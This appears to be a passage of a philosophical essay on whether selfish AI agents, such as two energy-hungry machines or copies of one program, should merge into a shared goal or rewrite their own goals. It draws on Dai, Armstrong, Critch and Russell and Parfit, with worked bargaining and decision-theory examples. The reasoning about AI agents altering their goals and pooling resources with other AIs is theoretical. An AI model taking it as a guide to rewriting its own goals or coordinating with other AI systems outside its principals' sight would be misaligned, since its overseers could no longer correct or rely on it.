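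A paperclip maker doesn't need to apply this discount, so it should merge whenever merging wastes less than trading does. A selfish agent needs the saving to be large enough to cover its doubt, and better contracts would shrink that saving. If policing used up only 4 units, trade would leave each machine 48, and q would have to exceed 0.99 for a selfish agent to merge. Forethought expects superintelligent systems to make iron-clad contracts and to lose very little in dealing compared with what they gain. In that case, even a slight doubt about the merger would make a selfish agent prefer trade.

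B can make up for some of A's doubt by offering a larger share. If the alternative is war, B will accept a weight on A's utility of up to about 0.70, which gives machine A 83 units. That share is worth 9.11 if it counts, so A can agree as long as q is above about 0.43. If q is lower, no weight is acceptable to both, even if B has no doubts.

The probability q reflects A's uncertainty about what its goal means in a situation its designers may never have considered, not a physical risk such as the merged agent failing to deliver the energy. An agent that understood its goal perfectly might set q to 0 or 1.

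After a merger, machine A no longer makes the decisions but can still benefit from them. A goal about what happens to A, such as keeping it charged, can survive because it doesn't matter who does the charging. A goal about what A itself does may not survive. If A wants to gather energy by its own efforts, or to control the supply itself, the merged agent can't do that for it. Similarly, someone who wants a comfortable income can hand their money to a trustee, but someone who wants to run the family firm gives that up by selling it, whatever the price.

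Goals about experience are harder to classify. If A wants to have certain experiences, charging the machine isn't enough, because something that counts as A must be running on it. The merged agent could keep A's old program running, with plenty of energy but no control over the supply. That might satisfy an agent that identifies with its program. An agent that identifies with the process now running, as some of Hao and Ho's models learned to do, would also need that process to continue uninterrupted, so it would set q close to zero for any merger that began by switching the process off.

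A and B can raise q by choosing how they merge. If each rewrites its own program and keeps running, A's process continues with a new goal. If they instead build a new agent and shut down, A's process ends. Both methods might leave machine A with the same 49 units, yet A could accept only one of them.

### When a fixed weight gives one side everything

If each machine instead values energy in direct proportion to the amount, war is worth 30 to each and trade is worth 45. The merged agent maximizes wa + (1 − w)b and, as with the paperclips and thumbtacks, gives everything to the side with more weight. If w is exactly 0.5, every division of the energy scores the same, so the agent might choose any of them.

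The difference is easier to see on a graph of the value A gets against the value B gets for every possible division of the 98 units. With square roots, the points form a quarter circle, and each weight selects a different point on it. With proportional values, they form a straight line from "everything for A" to "everything for B", and any weight other than 0.5 selects one of the two ends.

The remedy is for A and B to bargain over the odds and then draw the weight at random. They could, for example, toss a fair coin to choose between 0.9 and 0.1. One machine will get everything, but before the toss A and B each expect 49 units, which is more than either expects from trade or war. If the alternative is trade, both will accept any odds that give A between about a 46% and a 54% chance of winning the draw. Both must give up control of their resources before the draw, because a loser that still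 controlled its machine could start a war and expect 30 units instead of none.

A draw can also help agents that seem to gain nothing from compromise. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain at the square of its size. To that agent, a half chance of getting all the matter in reach is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. A fair draw offers the same half chance as war, without the destruction. If A and B valued energy this way, each would expect a value of 1,800 from war (half of 60²) and 4,802 from the draw (half of 98²).

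In some cases, equal weights give each machine the same chance of getting the energy as a coin toss would, and waste less of it. Suppose one of the two supply lines leaks 10% of the energy it carries, and nobody will know which until after the merger. An equal-weight agent sends everything down the intact line, so each machine expects 49 units. A toss would sometimes send the energy down the leaking line, so each would expect only about 46.6. But if A and B knew beforehand which line leaked, the machine on that line would expect nothing from an equal-weight merger and would refuse it.

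Tomasik's egoists don't value resources in proportion to the amount, since a few copies satisfy them, but the Forethought essay suggests that great wealth may change this for selfish agents. Once an agent has met the wants that take few resources to satisfy, the ones left are those for which more is always better, and these can be selfish too. According to the essay, parties with such wants are unlikely to both gain from trade unless they find "hybrid goods" that satisfy both, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. A and B have no hybrid good, because the same unit of energy can't charge both machines. If they value energy in proportion to the amount, their only reason to merge is to save what they would use for fighting or policing.

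A fixed weight can also fail when the agents want something indivisible. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. Each gets nothing otherwise. They can't both succeed, and an equal split would give neither any utility. An agent that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever target had the better chance, even if the difference was tiny. If the two AIs knew the chances in advance, the one with the worse chance would refuse to merge.

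A and B might both agree to something close to an even chance, but under standard decision theory, an agent can't value a gamble between two outcomes more than the better outcome. Dai inferred that two rational AIs might be unwilling to merge into a rational agent but willing to merge into an irrational one. The random draw avoids this result because it happens before the new agent exists. A and B prefer the draw to any fixed weight, and the agent they then build is an ordinary maximizer of either paperclips or staples.

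### When the two agents disagree about the facts

Dai's second example involves different beliefs. Two AIs find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. If they stay separate, both will try, and each expects a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45, which makes an attempt worth only 1.35. The merged agent would therefore spend the dollar elsewhere and get 2. Both AIs can foresee this, so both refuse to merge.

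Each AI judges the merger by its own beliefs as well as its own goals, and each is confident that the other is wasting a dollar. An outsider might still prefer the merged agent's choice, since at most one of the guesses is right.

Machines A and B could fail to merge for the same reason if they disagreed about who would win the war. If each is 95% sure of winning, each expects 7.36 from fighting and 7 from an equal-weight merger, so they fight. Both prefer fighting once each puts its own chance of winning above about 90%. Tomasik mentions disagreement about the odds as one possible reason animals fight over resources they could divide without injury.

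In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what a shared agent should do when its owners have different beliefs. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when the owners have the same beliefs, such a policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell proved that this fails when beliefs differ.

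In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color, so a robot that gave fixed weights to their utilities would ignore it. If the weights were nearly equal, the robot would cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

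The robot can get this result by using each owner's beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that owner, and multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot has since observed. Suppose each weight starts at 0.5 and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while cutting it in half scores 10.

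An agent that followed these rules would also solve the problem of the safe. It would judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, try both guesses, and give the contents to whichever AI was right. Each AI would expect 2.7, the same as if it had stayed separate, so their disagreement would no longer be a reason to refuse the merger. Machines A and B would need to bet on something other than the war, since merging would prevent it. They might be able to bet on a simulated war, if both trusted the simulation.

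These bets can leave one side with very little. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the merged agent then makes ten observations, each of which A had given a probability of 50% and B had given 60%. A's weight falls to about 0.14. With square-root values, A gets about 2.5 of the 98 units. A would have agreed to this beforehand, because it expected its own predictions to be better. Critch and Russell assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. They also point out that such contracts work only if the losers are still willing to honor them after the bets are settled.

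### When the merged agent changes its goals again

The merged agent will judge any later change by the merged goal, so a merger that passes A's test can lead to another that A would have refused. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and weight both products equally, because each expects to get more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from working with it would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer ends up opposed to paperclips, although each change passed the test when it was made.

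Miller and colleagues propose that when the paperclip maximizer first changes its goal, it should also give itself a strong aversion to any further change that would leave it worse off by its original utility function. In the first merger, it puts less weight on paperclips only because its partner puts more weight on them, an exchange they call "conservation of preferences". The aversion would extend that protection to later deals.

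The partner needs protection too. Miller and colleagues observe that a thumbtack maximizer has little reason to trust an ally that could stop valuing thumbtacks the next time it changes its goals. If A's safeguard covered only energy for machine A, the merged agent could later drop machine B from its goal whenever that benefited machine A. B therefore has reason to insist on a matching safeguard. With both in place, the merged agent could change its goal again only if neither machine would lose by it.

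## Do selfish agents with copies have a reason to change early?

Machine A gives something up by merging because a compromise goal gives weight to machine B's energy, which A doesn't value. An agent that expects to split into copies may not have to give anything up. Each copy will be a continuation of the agent, so the agent's present goal may already count what happens to all of them. The copies' goals conflict only after the split, when each copy wants things for itself alone.

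Dai gives an example in the discussion below the 2011 post *where do selfish values come from*. An agent is about to split into two copies. One of them will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the agent has an equal chance of becoming either copy, it can compare the two policies beforehand:

- If the chooser gives, the agent expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.
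- If the chooser takes, the agent expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

The agent therefore wants the chooser to give. But the chooser will know which copy it is, so giving will be worth 0 to it and taking will be worth 1, and it will take. The agent can foresee this and do better by rewriting its goal before the split, for example from "pleasure for me" to "pleasure for either copy". Dai concluded that an egoist in this position would want to become some other kind of agent.

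Goal-content integrity usually gives an agent a reason to leave its goal alone, but it gives a selfish agent with copies a reason to rewrite that goal. Copying preserves every word of the agent's program while changing what "me" refers to, as with the two robots and their battery. The agent therefore has to change the words to keep pursuing what it wants now.

The example assumes that the agent counts both copies as its future. An agent that counts only the copy in its old body, and knows that this copy will choose, already prefers taking, so it has no reason to change early.

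### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai's post lists three designs for a selfish agent:

- The agent scores its own inputs. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximizing the reward it expects to receive.
- The agent scores the state of the world, using a detailed description of itself that its designers wrote into the goal at the start.
- The agent scores the state of the world by a rule that changes as it learns. It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

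Only the agent with the built-in description would leave its goal alone. The other two are not "reflectively consistent", which means they would replace their own design if they could.

Dai tested this with a thought experiment called the Counterfactual Mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for a payment. On heads, it rewards the agent, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the payment is 1 unit and the reward is 3. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, and being the kind that refuses has an expected value of 0. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that scores its own inputs knows that paying would only lose it a unit, so it refuses. The agent with the changing rule also refuses, because it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw heads.

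Some readers doubted that the mugging has a right answer, and Dai offered the copying example as a related objection that might be easier to accept. Both copies will really exist, so the agent doesn't have to care about what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way.

A built-in description removes the conflict, but the result depends on which one the designers pick. Suppose the two copies will run on machines 1 and 2, and each copy is equally likely to be the chooser.

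| What both copies want | Chooser on machine 1 | Chooser on machine 2 | Average pleasure per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure for me | takes 1 | takes 1 | 0.5 |
| Pleasure for machine 1 | takes 1 | gives 2 | 0.75 |
| Pleasure for either copy | gives 2 | gives 2 | 1 |

With the goal "pleasure for machine 1", the copy on machine 2 works for machine 1 and gets nothing itself. That suits an agent that cares only about machine 1, which gets 1.5 units on average. An agent that expects to be either copy does better with "pleasure for either copy".

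Dai pointed out that nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replied that a brain needs only a pointer, just as a computer can store the position of some data in a file without storing the data. The pointer still works if someone moves the whole computer, but on a computer with different files it picks out different data. This may explain how a creature can be selfish without a self-description.

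### Freezing or rewinding

The agent whose concern narrows as it learns can fix its goal at any time, and the earlier it does so, the more copies the goal covers. Suppose eight copies start at once, and each then learns three yes-or-no facts that together identify it. At first, every copy cares about all eight. After learning one fact, it cares only about the four copies that learned the same thing. After two facts, it cares about two copies, and after three, only about itself.

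Dai expected an AI of this kind to freeze its values by writing its present concerns into an unchanging goal. If all eight copies do this before learning the first fact, they share one goal. If they do it after learning the first fact but before the second, they form two blocs of four, and each bloc cares only about its own members. If they wait until they know all three facts, they end up with eight fixed-reference goals that have nothing in common. Freezing that late keeps them from becoming more selfish, but they are no closer to merging than eight strangers would be.

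The other option is to rewind to an earlier goal. A copy that has learned all three facts could decide that it was a mistake to stop caring about the other seven, and restore the goal it had before the first observation. That would remove its selfishness and make merging easy. But the copy has no reason to do this, because it now cares only about itself, and by its present goal, switching to one that counts all eight copies would be a loss.

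Dai thought people might still rewind, because they don't judge their values only by their current values. They also use something Dai called "normativity" or "philosophy" and found mysterious. Dai didn't decide between freezing and rewinding, and allowed that someone might keep an inconsistent way of deciding because they value not having too alien a mind. But for agents that judge every change by their present goal, only freezing makes sense, and it produces a shared goal only if they do it early.

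### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a ticket

In one betting puzzle, learning a single fact can change what a selfish agent is willing to do. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, studied several versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers use to examine how agents should reason when they don't know where or when they are. In the "incubator" version, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one woman, Beauty, in Room 1. On tails, it creates two identical Beauties, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look the same, so a Beauty who wakes up can't tell which room she is in or how the coin landed.

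Each Beauty is selfish, with preferences that Armstrong sums up as "everything to me!" Suppose one of them knows that anyone in Room 1 will get the chance to buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before she knows her room, she asks what price she should commit to paying. Call the price x. If the coin landed heads, she is certainly in Room 1, so she buys the ticket and gains 1 − x. If it landed tails, she has an even chance of being in Room 1 and losing x, and an even chance of being in Room 2 and losing nothing, for an average loss of x/2. The commitment is worth

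½(1 − x) + ½(−x/2) = ½ − ¾x,

which is positive for any price below 2/3.

She then learns that she is in Room 1. If the coin landed tails, she now loses the whole price, and the ticket is worth

½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x.

This is positive only for prices below 1/2. At a price of 0.60, she would have committed to buying, since the commitment was worth 0.05, but now she refuses because the purchase is worth −0.10.

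Learning that she is in Room 1 tells Beauty a fact about the world, but it also changes her goal. Before, she scored tails by averaging the results for the women in both rooms, because she might have been either. Now she counts only the result for the woman in Room 1. She has stopped caring about the other woman, whose interests made up half of the tails score, so her possible loss has doubled.

A selfish Beauty can't rely on a promise to herself. Armstrong's principle of commitment applies only if the later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences, and her preferences change when she learns her room. To be sure of buying at 0.60, she has to change what she will want. In a footnote, Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that can change their own definition of it will be motivated to do so.

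The ticket is weaker evidence for this than the copying example, because the reversal depends on Armstrong's way of calculating. He avoids assigning probabilities to being one copy or another, so heads keeps a weight of ½ in both calculations. A Beauty who used ordinary probabilities could avoid the reversal. Suppose she starts by giving heads a probability of ½ and each of the two tails cases, Room 1 and Room 2, a probability of ¼. Learning that she is in Room 1 rules out the Room 2 case and raises the probability of heads to ½ ÷ ¾, or 2/3. She would then pay up to 2/3, as she planned. If she starts by giving each of the three cases a probability of 1/3, she pays up to ½ both before and after learning her room.

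Dai objected that the calculation also goes wrong in everyday cases. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, tells 99 people the true result, and tells one person the opposite. Anyone who hears "heads" should be 99% sure of heads. But suppose a selfish agent who hears "heads" is offered a bet that costs x and returns 1 if the coin landed heads. If she averages only over the people who heard what she heard, she gains 1 − x in the heads world and loses x in the tails world, so she will pay at most ½.

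Adjusting probabilities can't remove the conflict in the copying example, because the agent making the choice already knows everything relevant, and the benefit of giving goes to a copy it no longer cares about. One Beauty's purchase, by contrast, never affects the other Beauty. The case for changing early is therefore strongest when a copy's choices can help or harm the other copies, for example if they compete for energy.

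Armstrong's paper also shows that a selfish agent's choices depend on how it defines "me". He considers a ticket that costs x and pays 1 on tails, which every woman the machine creates can buy. On tails the machine creates both Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads it creates just one of them, with equal chances. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty counts only the woman with her own body. She loses x in a quarter of cases, loses nothing in the quarter where only Snow White exists, and gains 1 − x in the remaining half, so she pays up to 2/3. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also counts Snow White's loss when Snow White exists alone, because their minds are identical. She loses x in half of all cases, so she pays only up to 1/2. Both versions of Sleeping Beauty are selfish, but if they froze their values, they would freeze different ones.

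### Changing at startup

If waiting makes selfish agents disagree, a well-designed agent should change before it learns anything. The commenter cousin_it drew this conclusion in a discussion of *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (Skalse, 2018), which points out that two copies of one program can work against each other, as the two robots do. According to cousin_it, that can happen only if the agents aren't very smart, because a very smart agent would rewrite itself at startup, before it observed anything, to maximize a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all its copies. The weight on each copy would be the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

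With two equally likely copies on machines 1 and 2, the sum is

½ × (energy for machine 1) + ½ × (energy for machine 2).

This is an equal-weight compromise goal, and the copies reach it without bargaining. They run the same program and have seen nothing yet, so they calculate the same prior and choose the same weights. Neither has to inspect the other's code or worry that the other will keep its old goal.

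Copies that never change their goals can still cooperate in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each copy can reason that the other will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, worth 3 units to each, and mutual defection, worth 1, so both cooperate. Armstrong notes that agents using causal decision theory would defect, because they consider only what a choice causes and would ignore the link between the two choices. The link also doesn't help in the copying example, where only one copy has a choice. Changing the goal works in both games, whichever decision theory the agent uses.

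The change has to come early because the benefit shrinks as the agent learns who it is. Let p be the probability that the agent will turn out to be the chooser in the copying example. Giving is then worth 2(1 − p) to it and taking is worth p, so a policy of giving beats a policy of taking by

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

If p is ½, the agent gains 0.5 by making sure that the chooser gives. If it sees a clue that raises p to 0.6, the gain falls to 0.2, and it reaches zero when p is 2/3. An agent certain of being the chooser would lose one unit by changing.

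One commenter on a later post by Dai thought a chooser that takes the unit is behaving irrationally, because it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies. The commenter compared not committing with hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences between an earlier and a later reward reverse as the rewards get closer. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* defends time-slice rationality, which supports the opposite conclusion. On this view, "you" are not a single decision-maker across different times, so rationality doesn't require your later choices to fit your earlier plans.

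Even if DiGiovanni is right, the agent has the same reason to change before the split, because a rewritten chooser would produce more of what the agent now wants than an unchanged one would. But in that case a plan to be generous may not be enough, since the chooser can reject it after the split without making a mistake. The agent has to carry out the rewrite while it still wants to.

An agent that knows which copy it is today may split again tomorrow, which gives it a new reason to care equally about the copies that will descend from it. This reason doesn't restore any concern for the copies it parted from earlier.

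### Can an agent really change before it learns anything?

Chris van Merwijk gave three replies to the startup argument in the same discussion. The first was that an agent might be unable to rewrite itself without observing something, for instance because it needs an external device. But if every copy wakes beside an identical device and reads the same manual, none learns which copy it is, and the argument is unaffected.

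Even weak clues can lead copies to fight if the clues differ between them. Suppose each of two copies notices something that makes it 60% sure of its own identity. If both then weight the copies by these probabilities, each favors its own machine by 60 to 40, and they will fight just as A and B would with those weights. Both may still prefer equal weights to a fight, but they now have to agree on them, and each has to trust the other to make the change.

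The second reply was that an agent may not know it has copies. It could prepare by adopting a conditional goal that gives equal weight to any copies that turn out to exist. The value of this change depends on how likely the agent thinks copying is. If it sees a 1% chance of ever facing Dai's example, changing is worth 1% of 0.5, or 0.005 units, so even a small drawback or risk of error in the rewrite would outweigh it. Someone could also copy an agent that had never considered the possibility, and by the time it found out, it might already know which copy it was.

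Van Merwijk's third reply, about architecture, is probably the most serious for real systems. Two human sociopaths who wanted to adopt a weighted average of their goals couldn't do it without large changes to their brains, and many plausible AI designs might have the same problem. A program can have a selfish goal without containing a line that mentions "me". Van Merwijk gives the example of two identical worms in different places, each of which acts for its own benefit just because of where it is. Another commenter, Linda Linsefors, pointed out that two agents trained to maximize reward will each pursue their own reward signal, and that these signals are physically distinct. Such an agent would have to rebuild the machinery that makes it selfish, which is harder than editing a formula, and do so before that machinery had given it any information.

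Cousin_it accepted that the argument was mostly about idealized agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT). *Updateless Decision Theory* presents UDT as a way to deal with dynamic inconsistency (having conflicting desires at different times). A UDT agent chooses the policy that looked best before it made any observations and follows it whatever it learns, so it pays in the Counterfactual Mugging. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the attitude this requires as being "all your copies at once" until you learn which one you are.

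It is less clear whether UDT shows that selfish agents ought to change. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists the inconsistency of indexical values first among unsolved problems. UDT avoids this problem only because its utility function takes descriptions of whole worlds as input, and these don't specify who "me" is. The theory therefore applies only to agents that already have impersonal goals, such as "energy for machine 1", so it would be circular to argue that a selfish agent should adopt an impersonal goal because UDT agents have them. Dai's copying example is an independent argument because it relies only on the pleasure that the agent already expects and wants.

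### Why the argument doesn't carry over to strangers

If machines A and B run different programs, they were never in the position of two copies at startup. A could never have turned out to be B, so B's energy doesn't enter A's goal, however early A changes that goal. If the weights came from A's prior, A would get a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.

Skalse thought the startup argument applied too broadly, because the same reasoning would suggest that any two very intelligent agents, copies or not, are unlikely to have different utility functions. Skalse argued that agents with different goals always have a reason to cooperate if enforcing an agreement takes fewer resources than fighting. Some might even adopt a shared goal through acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Cousin_it replied that copies hardly need to trade, because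 identical programs reason identically until they observe something. Agents with different programs would actually have to trade, and cousin_it said nobody at the time could formalize how.

Armstrong makes a similar distinction. Identical agents can treat cooperation as a single decision, since neither can expect to gain at the other's expense by following the same strategy. Agents that differ may disagree about who should get most of the benefit, so they have to negotiate. He adds that if two agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want both of them to accept every available means of cooperating. Strangers have no ancestor whose goal covered them both and who could have made the change for them.

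Some agents fall between copies and strangers. Suppose a developer ships thousands of machines with the same program, and each reads its goal from a separate file when it starts. Before a machine opens its file, it wants only to achieve whatever goal the file contains, so it is in the same position as every other machine from that developer. At that point it could adopt a weighted sum of all the goals the files might contain, for the same reason a copy would. It no longer has that reason once it has read its file.

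Differences in strength have the same effect as differences in goals. Two copies that didn't yet know which of them would control the stronger machine would choose equal weights. If A knows it has an 80% chance of winning a war with B, it can hold out for a weight of about 0.62, as in the earlier bargaining example. Its past goals give it no reason to accept less.

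## Can self-interest itself recommend becoming less selfish?

Machines A and B run different programs, so no common ancestor could have changed their goals for them. Any reason A has to adopt a less selfish goal must come from the selfish goal it has now. The philosopher Parfit (1984) studied the human form of this problem in *Reasons and Persons*. He began with the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that their own life go as well as possible for them.

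According to the self-interest theory, it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. Parfit calls someone who never does this "never self-denying". He argues that having this character can be bad for you even if you never make a mistake, although it seems ideal by the theory's own standard.

In one of his cases, a woman's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver for miles is a stranger. She offers the stranger a large reward for a lift, to be paid when they reach her home. But she can't lie convincingly, and she never does what she believes would be worse for her. Once she is home, paying would only cost her money, so she wouldn't pay. The stranger can see this and drives on. She can't get around this by deciding to pay, because nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do. If she had been the kind of person who keeps promises at her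 own expense, the stranger would have driven her home.

Another case is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. If happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate's desire is good for her even though it causes overwork that is bad for her.

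Parfit denies that these cases refute the Self-interest Theory. The theory applies to everything a person can change, including motives, so it implies that the driver should make herself trustworthy if she can. If she could have done this and didn't, her night in the desert doesn't count against the theory, just as a patient's death doesn't count against a doctor whose advice the patient ignored. Parfit also says that the theory could be correct even if everyone would be better off not believing it.

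So self-interest can recommend a less selfish motive. Whether the motive has to be genuine depends on where the benefit comes from. Kate benefits from wanting to write good books, and pretending to want this wouldn't make her work less boring. The driver benefits from what the stranger expects her to do, so anything that reliably made her pay would work as well. Machine A is more like the driver, because caring about machine B's energy doesn't charge A, and A gains only if B responds.

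### Different aims and common aims

Parfit also asks what happens when everyone in a group follows the same theory. An agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims, while an agent-neutral theory gives them all the same aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Parfit introduced these terms, but Thomas Nagel had earlier drawn a version of the distinction using "subjective" and "objective".

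The Self-interest Theory is agent-relative, and in the prisoner's dilemma it leads both machines to raid, so each ends up with 1 unit instead of 3. Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each is certain to achieve their own aims less well than if no one had.

Common aims can't fail in this way. Suppose A and B share an aim and their actions together produce the best possible outcome by that aim. Neither could have improved the outcome by acting differently, so both have followed the aim successfully. Success by both is therefore compatible with the best outcome, so it can't be certain to lead to a worse one.

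Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee the best outcome, however. Suppose machines A and B both want to maximize their total energy, and each must connect to one of two supply lines. They get 6 units in total if both choose the first line, 4 if both choose the second, and none if they choose differently. If both choose the second, neither can improve the total by switching alone, so they get 2 units less than they could even though each is doing its best for the shared goal. A single merged agent would connect both machines to the first line. This is a reason for A and B to build one agent instead of rewriting themselves separately.

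Parfit's result also requires agents to share a common aim, not just to have goals that are worded impersonally. If A wants energy for machine A and B wants energy for machine B, each has an impersonal goal, but their aims differ. Parfit illustrates this with two parents who can't communicate. Each can save their own child from one harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If each saves their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. Neither parent is selfish, but they would need a common aim, such as the good of both children, to escape the dilemma.

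Parfit concludes that we should revise common-sense morality, which tells parents to put their own children first, because a morality should say how everyone ought to act. The Self-interest Theory only says what is rational for an individual. If people had to choose one code for everyone to follow, self-interest would lead them to choose some form of morality, but the Self-interest Theory was never meant to be such a code. Adams (1989) summarizes Parfit as holding that both theories are self-defeating in some way but only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms".

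Defenders of self-interest often criticize people who live for the moment, because someone who always pursues only their present aims may achieve less at every time. Parfit gives his own untidiness as an example. At any moment he does best by not wasting energy on tidying up, but never tidying means he always achieves less. If this counts against living for the moment, the prisoner's dilemma seems to count against selfishness. If it doesn't, the defender has lost an argument for caring about the future. This may trouble a person who is selfish because of an argument, but it wouldn't trouble machine A, which simply has a selfish goal.

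### Why nobody moves first

For A, then, the case for common aims is a case for a joint change, since machine A gets nothing if A changes alone.

One way around this is what Parfit calls a joint conditional agreement, in which each party promises to cooperate if all the others promise too. If everyone is trustworthy, each has a selfish reason to join, because the agreement won't take effect otherwise. Two machines might easily reach such an agreement, but Parfit thinks large groups will rarely get everyone to agree.

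A smaller group may be enough. Suppose there are ten machines, and each can give up 1 unit to produce 3 units that all ten share equally. A machine that contributes alone gets back 0.3 and so loses 0.7. If all ten contribute, each gains 2. Parfit defines a threshold as the smallest number of contributors at which each of them does better than if nobody had contributed. Here the threshold is four, because four contributions return 1.2 units to each machine, which is more than the 1 unit each contributor gave up, while three return only 0.9.

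At the threshold, the four contributors gain 0.2 each, while the other six gain 1.2 each without contributing. A contributor that dropped out while the other three continued would get 0.9. Parfit thinks parents ought to contribute to goods like this for their children when enough others will, but a selfish machine needs a different reason. It has one if the agreement ends as soon as anyone leaves, because its choice is then between 0.2 and nothing.

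### Ranking the outcomes differently

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, the economist Sen (1974) discussed choosing between different orderings of outcomes. According to Peacock's summary in *Conclusion*, Sen's central point about the prisoner's dilemma is that players who cooperate because they follow a moral rule do better even by their "true" preferences. They act on an "as-if" ranking, meaning they choose as though they ranked the outcomes differently than they really do.

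The table gives machine A's actual ranking and two rankings it could act on instead, with 1 as the best outcome.

| Outcome | Units for A, B | Selfish | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A raids | 4, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither raids | 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both raid | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only B raids | 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The assurance ranking is the selfish ranking with the top two outcomes swapped. A machine acting on the assurance ranking cooperates if it expects the other to cooperate, and raids if it expects the other to raid. A machine acting on the other-regarding ranking cooperates whatever it expects the other to do.

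If both machines act on the other-regarding ranking, neither raids, and each gets the second-best outcome on its selfish ranking. Had both acted on their selfish rankings, each would have got the third-best. Two machines acting on the assurance ranking can also avoid raiding, but only if each expects the other to cooperate.

A joint change is therefore good for both, but A's best choice still depends on what B does. Suppose that each machine can see which ranking the other will act on, and that two machines using the assurance ranking expect each other to cooperate. Machine A then gets the following number of units:

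| | B selfish | B assurance | B other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A selfish** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **A assurance** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **A other-regarding** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If B is selfish, A loses nothing by switching to the assurance ranking but loses one unit by switching to the other-regarding one. The assurance ranking is also more stable. If both machines use it and A goes back to being selfish, A drops from 3 units to 1, because B sees the change and starts raiding. If both are other-regarding, A can get 4 units by going back to being selfish.

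An equal-weight compromise goal has the same weakness as the other-regarding ranking, because it also makes A cooperate whatever B does. Changing the weights can't produce the assurance ranking. With weight w on A's energy, the outcome where only A raids scores 4w and the outcome where only B raids scores 4(1 − w), so the two scores always add up to 4. The assurance ranking requires the first score to be below 3 and the second below 1, which would make their sum less than 4. A merger therefore has to protect A by making each machine's change of goal conditional on the other's.

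### Does a good reason for the motive justify the act?

Suppose the stranded driver has made herself trustworthy and is now safely home. The philosopher David Gauthier thought it would be rational for her to pay. In his view, people should choose the dispositions that are best for them, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

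Parfit's main example, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, is about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber may well kill the whole family even if the man obeys, so that nobody can identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats don't work on him in that state, so the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was clearly rational. But while drugged, the man burns manuscripts that he wants to preserve. This does nothing to deter the robber, who has already seen him take the drug. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts is rational because it results from a state that was good for the man to be in. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

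Gauthier changed his view over the years, partly in response to another of Parfit's examples. Two people share a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to blow it up. The victim makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and lets the other see this. In a careless moment, the bomber threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. If the victim ignores the threat, both will die. Parfit considers three principles that Gauthier might apply:

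- An act is rational if the agent had good reason to expect the disposition behind it to be beneficial. Gauthier at first accepted that this made it rational for the victim to refuse the coconut and die.
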